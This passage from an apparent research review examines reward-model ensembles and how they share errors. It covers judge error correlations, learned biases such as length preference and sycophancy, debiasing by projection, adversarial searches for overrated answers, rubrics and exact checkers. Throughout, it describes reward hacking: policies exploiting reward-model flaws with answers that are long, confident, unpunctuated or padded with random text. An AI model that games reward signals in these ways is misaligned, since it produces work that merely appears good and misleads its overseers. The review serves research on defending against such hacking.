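Judges from the same family had only modestly more correlated errors than judges from different families. On the sentence task, the average error correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. A panel of nine judges would have an effective number of 2.0 at the first correlation and 2.2 at the second. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. On RewardBench, the difference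 between same-family and cross-family pairs was larger, at 0.11.

Both studies tested general language models, not reward models that output a number. Training on comparisons could make the errors of reward models more varied or more alike, though more alike seems likelier if all members learn from the same dataset.

### What members learn from the same comparisons

Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models learn how a dataset was made as well as what people prefer. In one of their two datasets, which contains answers from 21 language models, the best predictor of a reward model's success on a comparison was which language models had written the answers. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain language models, and they memorised comparisons in which people had preferred an answer from a less favoured one. In the other dataset, the reward models did much worse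 on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people were recruited in a second round, and the reward models seem to have memorised traits of that group.

The reward models relied on compliance and length as cues, so they had to memorise exceptions. They did much worse on unseen comparisons in which people had preferred a refusal. In the first dataset, the comparisons they got right only after seeing them often had a very short preferred answer, sometimes a single word.

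These exceptions are a good example of shared errors. For each comparison, Verhoeven and colleagues averaged the results of the five reward models that were not trained on it. A low average means the five tended to make the same mistake. However, the models' training data overlapped heavily, and they all started from the same base model.

Giving members separate data would reduce the overlap, which was about half for any two members of Gleave and Irving's ensembles. But splitting the data randomly does little to counter a preference found throughout the dataset, such as annotators' liking for long answers.

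Splitting also leaves each member with less data. Five members that divide 100,000 comparisons get 20,000 each, and Christian and colleagues found that the base model still had a clear influence with that much data. Separate data can therefore make members more dependent on their pretraining, which is a problem if they all share a base model.

Training ensemble members on different groups of raters might help more than using random splits. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine language models on the same tasks. The comparison is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable and measures their errors against their own majority label. None of these studies trained ensemble members on separate groups of raters.

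### Training members to disagree

Members can also learn different rules from the same data. Suppose the preferred answer in every labelled comparison is both longer and more accurate. A reward model that follows length and one that follows accuracy will fit the labels equally well, but ordinary training may produce five models that all follow length.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced a method for such cases. It trains several models to fit the labelled data while making different predictions on unlabelled inputs, and then uses a few labels to find out which model is right. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), which applies a version of the method to images, adds this quantity to the usual training loss:

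μ · (mutual information between the predictions of each pair of models) + ν · (KL between each model's share of each label and the expected share)

The first term is low when one model's prediction gives no information about the other's. The second term keeps a model from lowering the first by always giving the same answer.

If two members always choose the longer answer, and it comes first half the time, the mutual information between their choices is 0.69 nats. It is also 0.69 if they always choose opposite answers, because each choice can then be predicted from the other. The unlabelled pairs must therefore include some in which the longer answer is more accurate and some in which it is less accurate. If these are equally common, the choices of a member that chooses by length and one that chooses by accuracy will have zero mutual information, and training will favour that combination.

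An alternative called Agree to Disagree pushes each pair of models towards different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) points out that such methods need a separate set of unlabelled, unfamiliar inputs, and proposes a way to do without one. For reward models, answers from a partly trained policy could serve as this set, but the policy may later find exploits that those answers do not contain.

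Too much disagreement is also harmful. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) argues that members should disagree on unfamiliar inputs but agree on familiar ones, because otherwise their disagreement raises too many false alarms. When a comparison has a right answer and two members choose differently, one of them must be wrong. Diversity training therefore confines an error to some members, but someone still has to identify them. CART's fit to labelled rare cases could do this by giving more weight to the member that follows accuracy, whereas a plain average of the two would keep half of the length error.

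The only test of diversity training on reward models appears to be that of Zhai and colleagues, who made the adapters in their ensemble point in different directions. They stacked one matrix from every adapter into a larger matrix and raised the ratio

(sum of the singular values) / (square root of the sum of their squares)

The singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. For two single-direction adapters of equal length, the ratio is 1 if the directions are the same and 1.41 if they are at right angles. This term applies to the adapters' parameters, not to their scores, so two adapters can satisfy it and still overrate the same answers. Nobody seems to have trained reward models to disagree in their scores on unlabelled answers.

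### Biases that a correction can remove

Researchers who know what a shared error looks like can try to remove it from each member directly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for known biases in four strong recent reward models and an older one.

On mathematics problems, the older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Averaging members with opposite length biases could cancel some of the error.

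All five models were biased against expressions of doubt, so averaging their scores would not help. Each model tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer began with that phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues take the vector that the reward model computes just before the score. They average it over answers with the unwanted feature and over answers without it, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction d. They then replace each vector h with

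h − (d · h) · d

which removes the part of h that lies along d. The score uses only what is left.

The correction reduced the bias against doubt in all five models and also reduced the length biases. In the older model, the rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the models chose among 64 answers to held-out mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list, and the correction clearly reduced this in three of the five.

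Two biases were hard to correct. The first was a tendency to agree with the user. When Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could answer correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The correction could not reduce this bias without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The second was a preference for the style of particular language models. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Verhoeven and colleagues' results suggest that preference data is one source of this bias.

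### Editing the last layer

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) correct reward models by changing the weights of the last layer. They built 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one with a specific flaw, such as made-up authority or missing caveats. In the legal and compliance pairs, which make up most of the set, the two answers are nearly the same length. Eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but some did far worse on particular flaws. One scored the good answer higher in only 21% of the pairs where the hacked answer left out necessary caveats.

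For each reward model, the researchers selected the three or four types of flaw on which it did worst. They took the training pairs that fooled the model and averaged the difference between the hacked and the good answer's final vectors. With one such direction d, they change the last layer's weights w to

w − α · (d · w) · d

With several directions, they remove the part of w that lies in the space these directions span.

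If the score is w · h, this edit with α = 1 gives exactly the same scores as Fein and colleagues' correction along the same direction. The methods differ in how they find the directions and how large a correction they make. Suppose w is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0). With α = 1, the new weights are (0, 4), and the score no longer depends on the feature. With α = 1.25, they are (−0.75, 4), and the feature lowers the score. The chosen α was above 1 for all eight models, so each edited model penalises the features it used to reward. This might create the kind of overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found for length, and members with the same edit would share it.

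On the selected flaws, the share of pairs in which the good answer won rose by an average of 24 points after the edit, according to the results table, although the text gives 21. Further training on the same examples mixed with general comparisons raised it by about 7 points. On the other flaws, the edit raised the share for five models and lowered it for three, by up to 1.9 points. Polished writing that hides errors, a flaw the researchers never selected for correction, became slightly harder to detect on average. The researchers did not train a policy against the edited models.

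Both methods can remove an error that every member makes, which no averaging rule can do. But someone must first recognise the error and supply examples, so the methods offer little protection against an exploit that nobody has noticed.

### CART's repairs for missing rare cases

Some shared errors may arise because the training data contains too few examples of a rare case. Liu proposes three ways to repair a reward model's vulnerable circuits before it joins the ensemble.

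The first is to add training examples that activate these circuits. Starting from a rare example x, CART generates variations x′ and keeps the one with the largest total activation:

x̃ = the variation x′ for which the sum of cᵢ(x′) over the vulnerable circuits is largest

Training then minimises the average of (r(x̃) − y(x̃))², where y(x̃) is the correct score for the new example. Liu does not explain where this score comes from. If it comes from another reward model, that model's errors pass into every member that trains on the example. Choosing the variation with the highest activation may also produce strange text that even careful human raters would find hard to score.

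The second repair adds a penalty to the loss:

strength · (sum over the vulnerable circuits of the variance of cᵢ(x) on rare inputs)

This penalty can harm a useful circuit, and training can also reduce it without changing any score. If a circuit's activation halves and its weight in the score doubles, the variance falls to a quarter but the circuit contributes the same amount to the score.

The third repair increases the weight of rare examples gradually. At training step t, the squared error of an example has the weight

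min(1, η · t) if the example is rare, and min(1, 0) = 0 if it is common

With η at 0.001, a rare example has a weight of 0.1 at step 100 and reaches its maximum of 1 at step 1,000. Common examples have no weight in this term but count through a separate term in CART's overall objective. Because the weight never exceeds 1, the schedule mainly delays the rare examples, although Liu presents it as a way to emphasise them without overwhelming the circuits early on. If the average runs over all training examples, rare examples never count for more in this term than they would in ordinary training.

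No experiment has tested these repairs. They could reduce a shared error if the new examples have trusted labels, but they would create a new one if all members get the same mislabelled examples.

### Better examples of the best answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also deal with rare examples, but they use "tail" to mean the highest-quality answers, not rare kinds of prompt. They argue that a reward model's accuracy on these answers matters most, because optimisation concentrates on whatever scores highest.

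The analysis applies exponential tilting to a starting policy whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top-scoring 10% of answers make up 15% of the trained policy's output when λ is 1, and 63% when λ is 0.1. A reward model that ranks the best answers correctly can therefore train a good policy even if it ranks the others badly. This fails if its errors lift poor answers to the top, as happens in reward hacking.

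Zhang, Wang and colleagues score answers with a rubric for each prompt, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A language model checks an answer against the criteria, and the score is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and the answer meets the first and last criteria, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. To refine a rubric, another language model examines the two highest-scoring answers from a pool and adds criteria that separate them. For one medical prompt, it added a requirement that the answer call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

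On medical questions, a policy trained with the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger model. A policy trained with rubrics refined over four rounds, using answers from several strong models, won 34.4%. The same language model wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so any error it made in both roles would not show in the win rates. But the score on a separate benchmark with criteria from experts also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. In long training runs, the refined rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

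A rubric could be a useful ensemble member, because an answer's length or tone can have little effect on its score for a criterion about urgent imaging. But a language model still writes and checks the criteria. Kohli's results suggest that this model's errors would overlap with those of other language models, and Yang and colleagues' medical experiment showed that a policy can exploit rubric scores too.

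### Searching for answers with wrong scores

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before a policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. If the target model's score r₁ is above its average for ordinary answers to the prompt, the policy's reward is

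r₁ − m · r₂

where r₂ is the second model's score and m is usually greater than 1. Otherwise the policy gets a lower reward. The researchers keep the answers with unusually large differences, pair each with an ordinary answer as the preferred one, and retrain the target model with about 1,000 such pairs added to its data.

In a test that treated a larger reward model as the truth, this search found a badly overrated answer for each of the 128 test prompts. It also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some of the answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. After two rounds of retraining, the search no longer worked, and a policy could train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

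The study also helps explain why disagreement penalties have had mixed results. The difference between the two models had almost no correlation with true quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for the adversarial answers. Disagreement therefore seems informative mainly when it is extreme.

The search is much less suited to finding shared errors. Suppose m is 1.5 and the target model gives two bad answers a score of 2 each. If the second model scores one of them −2, the policy's reward for that answer is 2 + 3 = 5. If it scores the other 2, the reward is 2 − 3 = −1. Training therefore steers the search away from answers that both models overrate. Finding such answers would require replacing r₂ with trusted labels or with a judge whose errors have a different origin.

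### Exact checkers

An exact checker can judge an answer by comparing the final result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running a program on a set of tests. It does not learn from preference data or inherit biases from a pretrained model, so neither can make it favour confident or flattering answers. It can still be wrong, for instance if the tests miss a bug or if faulty reasoning leads to the right number.

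Adding a checker to a weighted sum reduces the other members' shared error but doesn't remove it. If the learned members all overrate an answer by 2 points and an accurate checker on the same scale has a weight of 0.2, the sum still overrates it by 1.6. It would be better to run the checker first and use the learned scores only to rank the answers that pass. Li, Woo and colleagues did something similar when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers. Nobody appears to have studied an ensemble that combines an exact checker with learned reward models.

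Programs cannot exactly check answers in most of the rare cases that concern CART, such as whether legal advice in Tamil is sound or whether an explanation suits a group of teenagers. Fein and colleagues note that most of their tests use questions with verifiable answers, although many important tasks are hard to verify. A program can sometimes check part of an answer, such as whether a cited court case exists, but an answer that passes can still give bad advice.

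For such tasks, the alternative is careful human judgement, which is expensive. Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers for the 784 legal and compliance pairs in Liu, Bo and colleagues' benchmark. Three law students then reviewed every pair under the attorneys' supervision.
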